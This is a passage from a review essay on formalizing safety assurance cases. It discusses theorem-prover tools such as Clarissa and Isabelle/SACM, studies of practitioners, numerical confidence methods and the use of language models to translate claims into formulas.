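false :- good_driver(X), bad_driver(X).
```

If another author labels a claim `careless_driver`, this rule will not apply. The rules about adequacy also need somebody who understands the subject. That work could be worthwhile, since a company can run the same rules on every later version of a large case.

The completeness check compares the case with a list of objects that the author has already defined, so it can find an unfinished assessment on the list but not an assessment that nobody thought of. It would probably have caught the unclassified hazards in the Nimrod safety case, but not the missing risk from refueling. The checks also rely on the author's labels, so a security assessment marked as complete passes the rule even if it is unfinished.

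It is hard to tell how much Clarissa has achieved in practice. Murugesan and colleagues chose the ArduCopter examples to illustrate the checks, and do not say how many errors the checks found that the case's authors had overlooked. They found entering the labels "tedious and time consuming", and added a language model to help. As results, they cite positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases for avionics and nuclear reactors. The feedback is encouraging, but people can like a tool that finds few errors, and the same people might have found more by rereading the case.

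### A drone in temporal logic

Brunel and Cazin (2012), in *Formal Verification of a Safety Argumentation*, gave each claim a much more precise meaning. They wanted software to check whether an argument was correct while engineers were still setting a system's requirements. Their example system consisted of a drone flying among other air traffic and the air traffic controllers.

One claim in the argument is that the drone's "detect and avoid" function is correct. Graydon quotes Brunel and Cazin's formula for this claim, which seems to mean that whenever an obstacle is closer than a set minimum distance, the distance stays above zero until it exceeds the minimum again. The formula is far more informative than a symbol like `correct(detect_and_avoid)` because it connects the claim to something engineers can measure.

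A reader can also object to the formula, because a drone that misses an airliner by a centimeter satisfies it. Another part of the argument may deal with near misses, but a prover would not check whether it does. To raise the objection, a reader has to understand temporal logic, a difficulty that Brunel and Cazin recognized. They offer the drone as an illustration of their framework rather than a test of it, and Graydon found no evidence in their work that ordinary arguments are often invalid or incomplete.

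### A secure door

Isabelle/SACM combines the theorem prover Isabelle with the standard storage format for assurance cases. Its developers kept the argument itself out of the prover's logic because putting it there would leave no room for informal reasoning, as Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues explain in *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019). A claim in ordinary English can contain a link to a theorem or a document, and the software reports an error if the linked item does not exist or is of the wrong type.

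In *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020) tried Isabelle/SACM on Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure area by checking a card and a fingerprint. Tokeneer suited a trial because its developers had published their specification and security arguments, and an independent assessment had already approved the system. The researchers modeled it with 60 state variables and 38 main operations. They proved three of its six security requirements. The original team had argued for these three only semi-formally. One of them is that an alarm sounds if somebody leaves the door open too long.

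The project offers rare evidence of how long such work takes. The case dates the formal version of the main entry requirement to 2 April 2019 and the finished proof to 10 April. That period does not include the much larger job of translating the system's specification.

While trying to prove the requirements, Foster and colleagues found weaknesses in the original specification and had to add or strengthen several invariants, which are conditions that must stay true whatever the system does. One missing invariant was that the system can be about to open the door only if it has a valid fingerprint or a certificate that makes the fingerprint unnecessary. The original developers had knowingly left some invariants out because they thought including them would take a long time and "add little to the assurance of correctness". Foster and colleagues agree that the omissions do not invalidate the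 specification.

A more worrying weakness concerns the second requirement, that the door may open automatically only at about the times when the user is allowed in. The original formal version refers to an operation during which the system's internal clock stands still, so a condition about time can be trivially true. Foster and colleagues could not prove the requirement properly without departing from that version, and left it unproved. A reviewer who saw only a completed proof of the original version might have believed that it established when the door could open.

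The argument around the proofs is much less rigorous. It includes the claim that the formal version of the entry requirement correctly expresses the English version. The software labels this claim "assumed", so people have to check it elsewhere. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that assurance cases "can never be fully formalised".

Foster and colleagues also mention that Woodcock and colleagues had tested Tokeneer in situations its designers did not anticipate and found problems with the design. One possible remedy is to check fingerprints on both sides of the door. Foster and colleagues left these problems outside the scope of their project, which is reasonable for a trial of a proof tool. But the problems also show a limit of the tool, since proving the stated requirements will not reveal one that nobody has stated.

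### Where the findings came from

A plausible hypothesis is that formalization helps when it links an argument to a model of the system but adds little when it only checks the argument's outline, with uninterpreted symbols in place of the content. The table groups the main findings by what exposed them. The last column is a judgement based on how provers work, since none of the projects tested it.

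| Finding | What exposed it | Would checking the outline have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The radiotherapy case assumed that the network delivers every message | A search through the system model | No, because the rule would have been valid without this premise |
| The control software confused gantry angles | The hospital's engineers, then a program verifier | No |
| The control software depended on a library mistake | A program verifier | No |
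| A misspelled name would have hidden errors from the operator | A search for broken references in the software | No |
| The radiotherapy case described a relay that did not exist | A person looking for evidence | Possibly, if the author had to cite evidence for that claim |
| Tokeneer's specification lacked several invariants | Attempts to prove requirements about the system model | No |
| Tokeneer's clock stood still in a requirement about time | An attempt to prove the requirement | No |

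The results fit the hypothesis well. No prover in these cases rejected an argument because its conclusion did not follow from its premises as written. The software found errors when it could compare the claims with a description of the machine or with the machine's own code.

Three of the radiotherapy findings came from examining code, and a company can run a program verifier without writing a safety case. The argument contributed a list of properties worth verifying. Pernsteiner and colleagues think this was a large benefit, since it let them build small tools for narrow questions instead of a general verifier. That seems right, though the informal diagram they drew with the engineers might have provided much of the same guidance.

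Formalizing an outline can still be useful. Rushby found the disconnected paragraph on integrity levels while translating Holloway's argument, without a model of the control system. An outline also takes much less work to write than a system model, and it can cover parts of a case that nobody knows how to model, such as whether staff have had enough training. A system model is most useful where engineers already have precise descriptions, and most of the Nimrod's failures were in areas without them.

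None of these projects included the comparison needed to separate these effects. Researchers would need to give similar teams the same system and the same number of weeks. One team could formalize the outline, another could build a system model, and a third could review the ordinary safety case and talk to the people who use the machine. An independent group could then compare the serious errors each team found.

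## Studies of the people who write, review and read the arguments

Comparing whole teams on a real system would be expensive. In 2015 Graydon proposed five smaller experiments with volunteers, each on one benefit or drawback of formalization.

| Subject | What the volunteers do | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Formal fallacies | One group reviews an argument for informal fallacies only, another for both kinds | Time taken, and how many formal fallacies people miss |
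| Effort | They translate an informal argument into logic | Time taken, allowing for practice and for experience with formal methods |
| Readers | People with the backgrounds of likely readers study a formal or an informal version | Reading speed and comprehension, and how training affects them |
| Templates | One group fills in ordinary templates and reviews the result, another uses software that checks the entries | Errors and time taken |
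| Evidence | Assessors judge whether the evidence is good enough, with or without formalization | Time taken, and how far the assessors agree |

Graydon thought that even data from one or two systems would be better than none.

### Finding formal fallacies

The first experiment would test whether provers save reviewers time. If reviewers can also look for formal fallacies in little extra time, and they miss few, a prover has little to offer. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Manual review is expensive, as Yuan and colleagues note, but we don't know how much of the cost comes from looking for formal fallacies.

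Researchers would probably have to plant the fallacies, since the 2006 audit found no strictly formal ones. They could then measure how often reviewers catch such errors, but not how often engineers make them.

The design would also miss problems that people notice while formalizing an argument, such as the gap Rushby found in Holloway's example. To record these, a third group could formalize the argument and write down every problem it notices. It should have the same total hours as the reviewers, or it might find more problems just by spending longer on the argument.

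### The effort of formalizing

*ACCESS* (2024), which presents a method for building assurance cases from engineering models, reports a trial in which three people each built a case for the same subsystem. The trial did not time translation into logic. The person who worked entirely by hand took about 505 minutes to produce 102 elements, or about 5 minutes per element. The two who used models took 262 minutes for 98 elements (about 2.7 minutes each) and 87 minutes for 110 elements (about 0.8 minutes each).

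The two people who used models also had to create modeling languages, which they could reuse on the next subsystem, so the method might save more work later. But only one person used each method, so the differences could be due to the people. The trial is some evidence that machine-readable cases can take less work to produce, but it doesn't show how much work a machine-checked case would take.

The cost of formalizing an argument matters for safety because the same engineers could be doing other safety work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out in *Safety Cases* that money for a safety case is likely to come from some other safety activity. If formalizing an argument takes a month, the fair comparison is with what those engineers would have found in a month of testing or talking to operators.

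### Filling in templates

Graydon knew of no evidence that mistakes in templates are common, so counting them in existing cases would be a sensible first step.

The count should separate obvious mistakes from dangerous ones. A colleague would probably notice "Railway hazards" where a system's name belongs. The name of last year's software version is more worrying, because software that checks only types would accept it. The benefit also depends on how often engineers use templates. Habli and colleagues say that people have reported very little reuse, especially between organizations, although few publish their experiences at all.

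### Agreement about evidence

Agreement between assessors is easy to overstate. Suppose two assessors each accept nine items of evidence in ten at random, without reading any of them. They will both accept 81% of the items and both reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)
        / (1 - chance agreement)
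```

If the assessors agreed on 91% of the items, and 82% agreement were expected by chance, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. An experiment on formalization would need to correct for chance agreement in this way, because assessors who mostly see finished cases probably accept most of the evidence and so would often agree by chance.

Kappa could rise for a bad reason, such as a "machine-checked" label making every assessor less critical of the same weak evidence. Researchers could test for this by including a few items they know to be inadequate, such as a test report for the wrong version of the software. The two auditors in 2006 often disagreed, but they were judging reasoning rather than whether the evidence was sufficient.

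### What readers can follow

Graydon's worry about losing readers also needs testing. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how well people understand formal and informal versions of the same assurance argument.

The nearest evidence comes from verification, where engineers check designs against formal specifications. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), automotive engineers at Bosch reported difficulty with formal notations and with interpreting the results of verification tools. They were still interested in using formal methods because these could reduce manual work. The researchers then tested whether explanations made the results easier to understand. The engineers felt more comfortable with the explanations, but the experiment had no control group.

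This supports Graydon to some extent, since managers and safety assessors may well find the notation harder than engineers do. But readers can feel comfortable with a notation without understanding it, and a verification result is different from a safety argument. A good comprehension test would ask readers to make a decision. The plant manager in the press example could read one version of the argument, then say whether mechanics may fit a lighter cage and which evidence would need replacing. Wrong answers are the errors that Graydon wants to weigh against those a prover finds.

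Some readers also struggle to follow ordinary diagrams, so Holloway suggested text formats in 2008. In *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, Heavner and Holloway (2017) propose two more, one like a structured paper and the other a table. They draw on psychological research about reading, which suggests that people who know little about a subject learn best from text that spells out every step, while people who already know it may learn more when they have to fill some gaps themselves. Repeating an assumption can also make an argument seem stronger than it is, so Heavner and Holloway recommend stating each one only once.

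The reading research did not test which format works better for safety arguments. If its findings carry over, writing out a side-claim for every step should help a new engineer more than an experienced assessor, but writing the side-claims in symbols could cancel the new engineer's benefit.

Notation may affect writers as well. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of the argument. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) cites that experiment as some evidence that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. An engineer trying to prove `safe(claim, system, context)` has the same aim, so a prover would not obviously reduce this bias.

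### How practitioners gain confidence

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and asked how they came to trust them. All 19 used review, 12 used defeaters and 9 used checklists. Only two used quantitative methods, which assign numbers to confidence. None of the three common methods requires a theorem prover. (Software can now do some reviewing, but *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which tested four language models that are now old, recommended keeping a human reviewer.)

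People may avoid a useful method because nobody has taught it to them or because their regulator doesn't ask for it, so low use of formal methods doesn't show that they don't work. The interviews do show that any new method has to fit around review, because everybody already does it. The popularity of defeaters is mildly encouraging for Assurance 2.0, which builds them into the argument, although a reviewer can raise a defeater without making any step deductive.

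An earlier study is more informative about why people write safety cases. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed, including developers, safety analysts, researchers and two assessors from a US federal agency. Seven of the nine mentioned communication as a benefit, and three said that writing a safety case gave them a framework for thinking about safety.

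In a follow-up survey, participants rated the importance of both benefits at 3.86 out of 5, and rated diagrams being easy to engage with at 3.14. These averages are possible with seven respondents but not with nine. With seven, the difference is only five points in total, and the sample is too small to support a ranking.

One safety analyst said of documenting the argument in ordinary safety cases, "It forces you to be more rigorous in your thinking." Advocates of formalization predict the same benefit from writing formal premises. Some of that benefit therefore comes from writing the argument down in any form, and an experiment would have to measure how much formalization adds.

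The participants rated navigating and understanding large cases as their biggest challenge. Five of them recommended adding text and tables to the diagrams. Software that can search a large case would help readers navigate it, but a formal version would give them one more thing to understand.

### What self-reports can show

Interviews are good evidence of which methods people use, what obstacles they face and which documents they read, but much weaker evidence of whether they make the right safety decisions. An engineer who approves a dangerous system may never find out, because an accident may not happen for decades, if at all. A survey conducted before the Nimrod fire would presumably have found widespread confidence in the aircraft.

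Selection bias makes the problem worse. Researchers interview people who write and assess safety cases, and few of them are likely to think their work is pointless. People who read one safety case and gave up are harder to recruit, but they are the readers Graydon is worried about.

Habli and colleagues raise this problem with Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), the main earlier study of whether assurance cases work. That study relied on interviews and on literature that contained very little systematic evidence. Habli and colleagues list seven claims from it, such as that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, but find them too broad to test easily.

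Mallory Graydon's *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases* (2020) derived narrower hypotheses. According to Habli and colleagues, each is a claim that one kind of argument gives some group of people more or better value of some kind than an alternative does. A hypothesis about formalization might be that machine-checked arguments help independent assessors find more missing premises than GSN diagrams do. Researchers could prove this wrong, which is an improvement on asking whether formalization "increases confidence".

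Habli and colleagues have two objections. The hypotheses leave out the type of system and the setting, and there are many of them without a theory to connect them. They want researchers to describe how a method is supposed to affect safety, step by step. For formalization, the steps might be:

1. The notation requires an engineer to write down a premise.
2. The engineer notices that the premise is doubtful.
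3. Somebody investigates and finds a problem.
4. The company changes the system.

Researchers could look for evidence of each step. If engineers write "all hazards have been identified" and move on, they have completed only the first step, and checking the argument with a prover will not make them carry out the rest.

Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may help because the manual work of producing them makes engineers understand their system better. Researchers often treat that work as a weakness. If Habli and colleagues are right, software that writes the formal premises would save time but remove this benefit.

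Habli and colleagues also outline a study of two aircraft systems: conventional software for wheel brakes, and a newer system that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to the familiar brakes but reduce safety incidents in the newer system. They add that too much rigor, such as formal mathematical notation, could be counterproductive because it complicates communication and hides uncertainties that are hard to formalize. Testing these hypotheses would mean tracking incidents over five years of operation.

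They doubt that managers would pay to assure the same system twice for an experiment, so they expect case studies in real companies to be more practical. That seems right for studying accidents, but a reading test needs only two versions of an existing argument and some volunteers, so cost is a poor reason not to run one.

### Keeping two versions

To avoid losing readers, advocates of formalization propose keeping the readable safety case and checking a formal version alongside it. BlackBerry QNX, which sells a safety-certified operating system, has tried something similar. Hobbs reports that, for six certifications between 2010 and 2016, the company prepared every argument twice. It gave external auditors a GSN version and its own safety engineers a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which probabilities show how strongly each claim supports others.

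A company can therefore maintain two versions for years and satisfy its auditors. But QNX stopped maintaining two versions in 2018, when it started recording doubts in the GSN version instead. Hobbs says this significantly reduced the work and uncovered more than twenty problems missed in earlier cases. Thirteen of them led to requests for the certification body to accept a plan to fix the problem later.

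One rule required programmers to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submitted a change for review. Programmers said they followed the rule, and a random audit supported this. But when asked whether they could think of any exceptions, some said that people did not always publish new results after revising a change. They had been worried about this for some time but had never had an occasion to mention it.

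This is the company's own account, and Hobbs accepts that ordinary audits could have found all the problems he describes. A belief network is also different from a logical proof. Still, QNX had put a good deal of work into the second version over six certifications, and these problems emerged when somebody asked a better question. That fits the view in Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) that a better process will improve safety cases more than new notations and tools.

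Two versions can also become inconsistent as a case is revised. Suppose a team revises a case 20 times and changes ten claims each time. If each change has a 2% chance of not reaching the formal version, the team should expect four mismatches among the 200 changes, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why even a careful team needs a way to detect mismatches.

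If the plant fits a lighter cage and somebody updates only the English version of the argument, the formal version will continue to cite the inspection of the old cage. The proof will still succeed, but it will no longer apply to the press in use. Storing each formula next to its English sentence would help, because software could then flag the formula for review whenever the sentence changes. Somebody who can read both would still have to decide whether they mean the same thing.

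## Tests of numerical confidence in assurance arguments

A reviewer who barely accepts a test report and one who has no doubts about it give a theorem prover the same premise. Some advocates of rigorous arguments therefore want to express the strength of the evidence in numbers.

One practical reason to quantify confidence comes from the DO-178C guidelines for aircraft software. Moving from the most critical level of software to the next removes only two of the 71 objectives, but the number that require independent checking falls from 33 to 21. Counting objectives doesn't measure how much weaker the evidence becomes. Rushby (2017) argued in a talk that if the evidence for the highest level is compelling, the evidence for lower levels must be less so, and that engineers need some measure of the difference.

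### What a piece of evidence adds

The obvious number to use is P(C|E), the probability that a claim C is true given the evidence E. This is a subjective probability, which means that it records how strongly an assessor believes the claim. A high value doesn't show that the evidence was any good, because the assessor may have believed the claim already. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which compare belief before and after seeing the evidence. One of these comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes:

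```
Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C|E) / P(C) ]
```

Suppose an expert is neutral about whether a program is free of unreachable code, so P(C) is 0.5. After reading the test results, the expert raises this to 0.9. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.8, and the measure is its base-10 logarithm, 0.26. A colleague who started at 0.9 and stayed there is equally confident, but the measure is zero because the tests did not change that confidence.

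Bloomfield and Rushby call 0.26 "rather lukewarm" and suggest probing the evidence further. That seems harsh, since an expert whose confidence starts at 0.5 can't score more than 0.30 even by becoming certain. Evidence about a claim that already seems likely also scores low. Raising confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the doubt to a tenth but scores only 0.04.

Another measure, from the statistician I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

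```
Good(C, E) = log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]
```

By this measure, moving from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.95 and moving from 0.9 to 0.99 scores 1.04, so the two measures rank these improvements in opposite orders. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such conflicts occur, but expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong. They see value in using several because each makes assessors consider a different question. Assessors benefit from asking how likely these test results would be if the program did contain unreachable code, even when they never calculate the logarithm.

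The mathematics also explains why varied evidence is more valuable. A second piece of evidence adds most when it is unlikely given the first alone, but likely if the claim is also true. After a program has passed a thousand tests, another pass is already likely, so a different kind of analysis should add more.

### Two rules for combining confidence

The next step is to combine confidence in the subclaims into confidence in their parent. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper used two rules, where doubt means one minus confidence:

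```
Product:        conf(parent)  = conf(1) × conf(2) × ... × conf(n)
Sum of doubts:  doubt(parent) = doubt(1) + doubt(2) + ... + doubt(n)
```

If a claim requires all its subclaims to be true and they are independent, multiplying the confidences in the subclaims gives the correct confidence in the claim. Adding the doubts about the subclaims, up to a total of 1, gives the worst-case doubt however the subclaims are related. When either rule is applied step by step, the result depends only on the claims at the bottom of the argument (its leaves), not on how the author arranged the claims above them.

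| Independent leaves, each with confidence 0.95 | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Five | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Deleting half the evidence therefore raises the score, because five claims are more likely to all be true than ten. The arithmetic is correct, but comparing the two scores as if they described the same argument is a mistake, because deleting a claim has the same effect on the calculation as being certain of it. Omitting a hazard made Rushby's control system easier to prove safe for much the same reason.

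Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out this problem themselves and replied that a step missing a necessary subclaim is no longer deductive, so people must repair the argument before recalculating the score. This deals with deletions that reviewers notice. If the team never identified the hazard, nobody will know that a subclaim is missing, and the score will be higher than if it had been included.

### Altering the authors' own examples

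*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) tested twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian belief networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, which lets assessors leave some of their belief uncommitted. Most of the papers supported their method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer.

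Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each example. They then changed the facts but kept the original rules and weights where possible, so that nobody could easily blame an implausible result on misuse of the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the other three had no example that the pair could reproduce, and the third had an example unsuitable for the purpose.

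A method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues shows how the test worked. Its original example has two hazards. A formal proof that the developers eliminated the first hazard scores 0.80 for sufficiency. A fault tree and test results for the second hazard together score 0.815. The method weights the hazards equally and averages their scores.

Graydon and Holloway extended the example to 21 hazards. The developers have eliminated the first twenty, each with its own proof, and the last has the fault tree and tests:

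```
(20 × 0.80 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801
```

Now suppose that somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so that its proof is void. The score for that hazard drops from 0.80 to 0.05:

```
(19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765
```

The overall score hardly changes, although nobody has shown that hazard 20 is under control. Ayoub and colleagues set no explicit pass mark, but they rejected an earlier argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only about 0.10, so the argument would pass. It would also pass, with a score of 0.777, if all the proofs were good but operating records showed hazard 21 occurring far more often than its limit allows.

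The score also depends on how analysts count hazards. If they describe the first nineteen as a single hazard, the same system with the same void proof scores (0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555. (Graydon and Holloway print 0.079, apparently because they divided by 21 instead of 3, so the effect is real but smaller than they report.)

Other methods failed differently. One multiplied confidence across hazards, so small doubts accumulated. If assessors were certain about four hazards, had very high confidence about thirteen and had high confidence about three, the method gave very low confidence in the system. It would give the same result if they were certain about nineteen hazards and had almost no support for the twentieth.

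Another method rated a hazard log partly on whether there was information about the competence of the staff. The log could therefore receive a very high rating even if the staff were two engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence. In a third method, confidence that the hazard analysis was complete could fall from 99.9% to 0.1% while confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

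Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that a method that fails in extreme cases might still be useful in ordinary ones, but its advocates would need experiments to show this. Only two of the twelve methods had any empirical support. For one, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about the method, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. For the other, 31 master's students rated small arguments. Their ratings differed from the method's about as much as from their own earlier ratings of the same arguments. This result is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same ratings to tune the method.

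### Judging soundness first

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods fail because people use one calculation to decide both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers judge soundness first. They would find that the void proof doesn't support its claim, which would leave every claim above it unsupported, whatever the average was. They calculate confidence only for arguments that pass this review.

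The numbers are then used to compare versions of an argument and decide where more work would help. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the absolute values "carry little significance". Bloomfield's 2024 slides for NCC Group, which now owns Adelard, say the purpose is to explore trade-offs and "not deliver verdict".

This is a good answer to the danger that a void proof will go unnoticed among nineteen sound ones. Giving it also means conceding most of Graydon and Holloway's conclusion, which was that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service. The numbers did not help find the void proof, because an assessor who knew about the wrong premises would enter 0.05 and one who didn't would enter 0.80.

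### The replacement rules

In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their paper withdrawing both the product and the sum of doubts for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) replaces them with a method that still works upwards from the evidence, but uses a formula that depends on why a claim has several subclaims. The table applies each rule to subclaims with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

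| How the subclaims support their parent | Rule | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent ways of removing doubts about the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |
| They overlap completely, so the weaker ones add nothing | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| They cover separate parts of the problem, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Take the weighted average | 0.865 |
| Each depends on the ones before it, which raises the second to 0.89 and the third to 0.95 | Multiply the conditional confidences | 0.761 |
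| Old rule: product | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
| Old rule: sum of doubts | Add the doubts | 0.55 |

The assessor then multiplies the result by their confidence in the side-claim, such as the claim that the two kinds of evidence are independent or that the list of hazards is complete.

Multiplying confidence figures is still appropriate in some arguments. Stephen Barrett and colleagues studied an argument that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company had to detect a new kind of cyberattack, then revise the safety case, then take the system offline. Confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them gives the right answer, about 22%. Adding up the doubts instead gives zero confidence, because they total more than 100%.

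For hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby use the weighted average. With equal weights, ten hazards at 0.95 average 0.95, and so do five, so deleting half of them leaves the score unchanged instead of raising it. If the hazards' scores differ, deleting the lowest-scoring one still raises the average. For the 21 hazards with one void proof, this rule gives 0.765, the same as the method it is meant to improve on. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, and they rely on the soundness review to catch it.

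The average also overstates the chance that every hazard is under control, which is what a regulator is likely to ask about. If assessors are 90% confident that each of two equally important hazards is under control, the average is 90%, but the chance that both are under control is only 81% if the two are independent. The average is still a reasonable estimate of how much of the risk the team has dealt with.

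Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim clearly improves the treatment of hazard completeness. In the example where confidence in safety barely changed, the new rule would lower it from 89.9% to 0.09%, although reviewers should already have rejected the argument as unsound.

The same multiplication works less well for independent evidence. Suppose that testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. If assessors are 90% confident that the two methods are independent enough, the final figure drops to 89.6%, which is lower than for testing alone. Even if the methods overlap completely, though, testing still supports the claim at 95%. Deleting the static analysis would therefore raise the score again, unless the argument from testing needs an equally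 doubtful side-claim of its own.

### Subjective logic

Subjective logic replaces a single probability with an opinion made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. This makes it possible to distinguish an assessor who has no evidence from one whose evidence is evenly split, which a single probability can't do. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic to assign an opinion to each claim and item of evidence in a GSN diagram and a calculation to each arrow.

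With *r* favorable observations and *s* unfavorable ones, the formulas are:

```
belief      = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief   = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)
```

Eighteen passed tests and no failures give the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1). No tests give (0, 0, 1), and fifty passes and fifty failures give about (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). The last two both correspond to a probability of 0.5 if the assessor had no initial leaning, but the team with no tests needs to start testing, while the team with mixed results needs to find out why half its tests fail.

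To carry an opinion from the evidence to a claim, someone must specify how well the evidence supports the claim. In an example, Herd and colleagues choose (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the evidence holds and complete disbelief if it doesn't. Evidence rated (0.9, 0, 0.1) then gives the claim a belief of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, with the remaining 0.14 uncertain.

The choice of 0.95 matters a great deal. When Herd and colleagues assigned complete belief to all three items of evidence in their example, belief in the top claim reached only 0.86. The remaining uncertainty came from the values they chose for the links.

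Graydon and Holloway tested an earlier method of this kind on an argument about an airport X-ray machine. They supposed that a proof strongly supported the software and that a failed test counted just as strongly against it. Belief in the software claim fell to 0.49, but belief that the machine was safe stayed at 0.90, because the method treated the software and a separate timer as alternatives. Herd and colleagues instead multiply the confidence in each part when a strategy divides a claim into parts that must all hold. That would lower belief in the machine's safety to about 0.4, which is much more sensible, but an engineer still has to recognize which of the two kinds of argument applies.

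### Where the numbers come from

The formula for test results counts observations without accounting for how informative they are, so eighteen runs of the same easy test produce the same opinion as eighteen demanding and varied ones. Herd and colleagues assume that sources of evidence are independent, but say that this assumption is often violated in practice, for instance when several metrics use the same dataset. They treat how to obtain good opinions as outside the scope of their paper.

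Bloomfield and Rushby likewise ask assessors or subject specialists to estimate how strongly the evidence supports a claim, how much weight each hazard deserves and how likely the hazard list is to be complete. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for such figures. One of the twelve methods needed nine probabilities for every step, and an argument might have thousands of steps.

These methods, then, mostly restate the expert's judgement of whether the evidence is adequate. If an expert enters 0.9 for a test report that deserves 0.6, none of the formulas will correct it. They can expose some inconsistencies, because Bayes' theorem connects the probability of the claim given the evidence with the probability of the evidence given the claim. An expert whose estimates of the two conflict has made a mistake somewhere, though consistent estimates can still be wrong.

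The calculations are more useful for finding out which judgements matter. Bloomfield and Rushby built a belief network for a program, its specification and the test oracle, which decides whether each test passed. With the values they assumed, an incorrect program had a 33% chance of passing. Requiring reviewers to be confident that they could test against the specification cut this to 13%, mainly by making the oracle more reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby admit they plucked the values "from the air", but a team that tried a range of values and kept getting a similar result would have good reason to examine its oracle.

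They also give a formula for the risk that remains when the argument itself may be wrong:

```
risk = confidence × (risk if the argument is right)
     + doubt × (risk if the argument is wrong)
```

Suppose an argument supports a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, assessors are 95% confident in the argument, and the rate would be one in 100,000 if the argument were wrong. The overall rate is then about one in two million, 500 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. At these levels of safety, raising confidence from 95% to 99% lowers the overall rate far more than improving the claimed rate does.

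It would therefore be useful to know whether assessors who say they are 95% confident are right 95% of the time. A company could record their estimates for claims that can later be checked, such as whether a program contains unreachable code, and count how many of the claims turn out to be true. This would be harder for claims about rare accidents, but it would at least show whose estimates are accurate enough to use in the formulas.

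## Language models as translators and reviewers of arguments

Until recently, formalizing an assurance argument meant paying a specialist to translate it by hand. A language model can now write a formula for a claim in seconds, and can redo the translation whenever the claim changes. This weakens the objection that formalization takes too much work, although nobody seems to have measured how many hours it saves once the time spent checking the results is included. It also makes it more important to check that the formula means the same as the claim, because an engineer who receives a finished formula may not think about the claim's meaning, as translating it by hand would require.

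### From a sentence to a checked formula

A typical pipeline has four steps:

1. An engineer writes a claim in ordinary language.
2. A language model receives the claim, some background and a list of permitted symbols, and writes a candidate formula.
3. A solver, which is a program that decides whether formulas are consistent or imply one another, compares the candidate with the other formulas in the argument. For example, it checks whether the formulas for the subclaims imply the formula for their parent.
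4. A person compares the formula with the original sentence and accepts or corrects it.

Trusta, an early tool of this kind, was a desktop program that Chen, Deng and Du (2023) describe as the first to use language models to create assurance cases and reason about them automatically. A model suggested subclaims for each claim and translated claims into formulas, which the user could correct. Solvers then checked the argument from the bottom up and produced a counterexample when a step failed.

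Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and PaLM 2, and found the models' assurance cases 50–80% similar to human-written ones. Similarity is a weak measure of quality, since a case that omits one fatal hazard can be very similar to a case that includes it. Chen and colleagues also report that in industrial examples their tool, Trusta, quickly found subtle problems that manual inspection typically misses. As in the other trials of formalization, the tool's builders were also the ones who applied it.

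The solver in step 3 does not receive the English sentence, so only the model and the person in step 4 can detect a formula with the wrong meaning.

### One claim, two formulas

Suppose that the safety case for the industrial press includes the claim "All emergency stop buttons on the press work." A language model could reasonably translate it in either of these ways:

```
Weak:    for every b, if button(b) then works(b)

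Strong:  there is some b such that button(b), and
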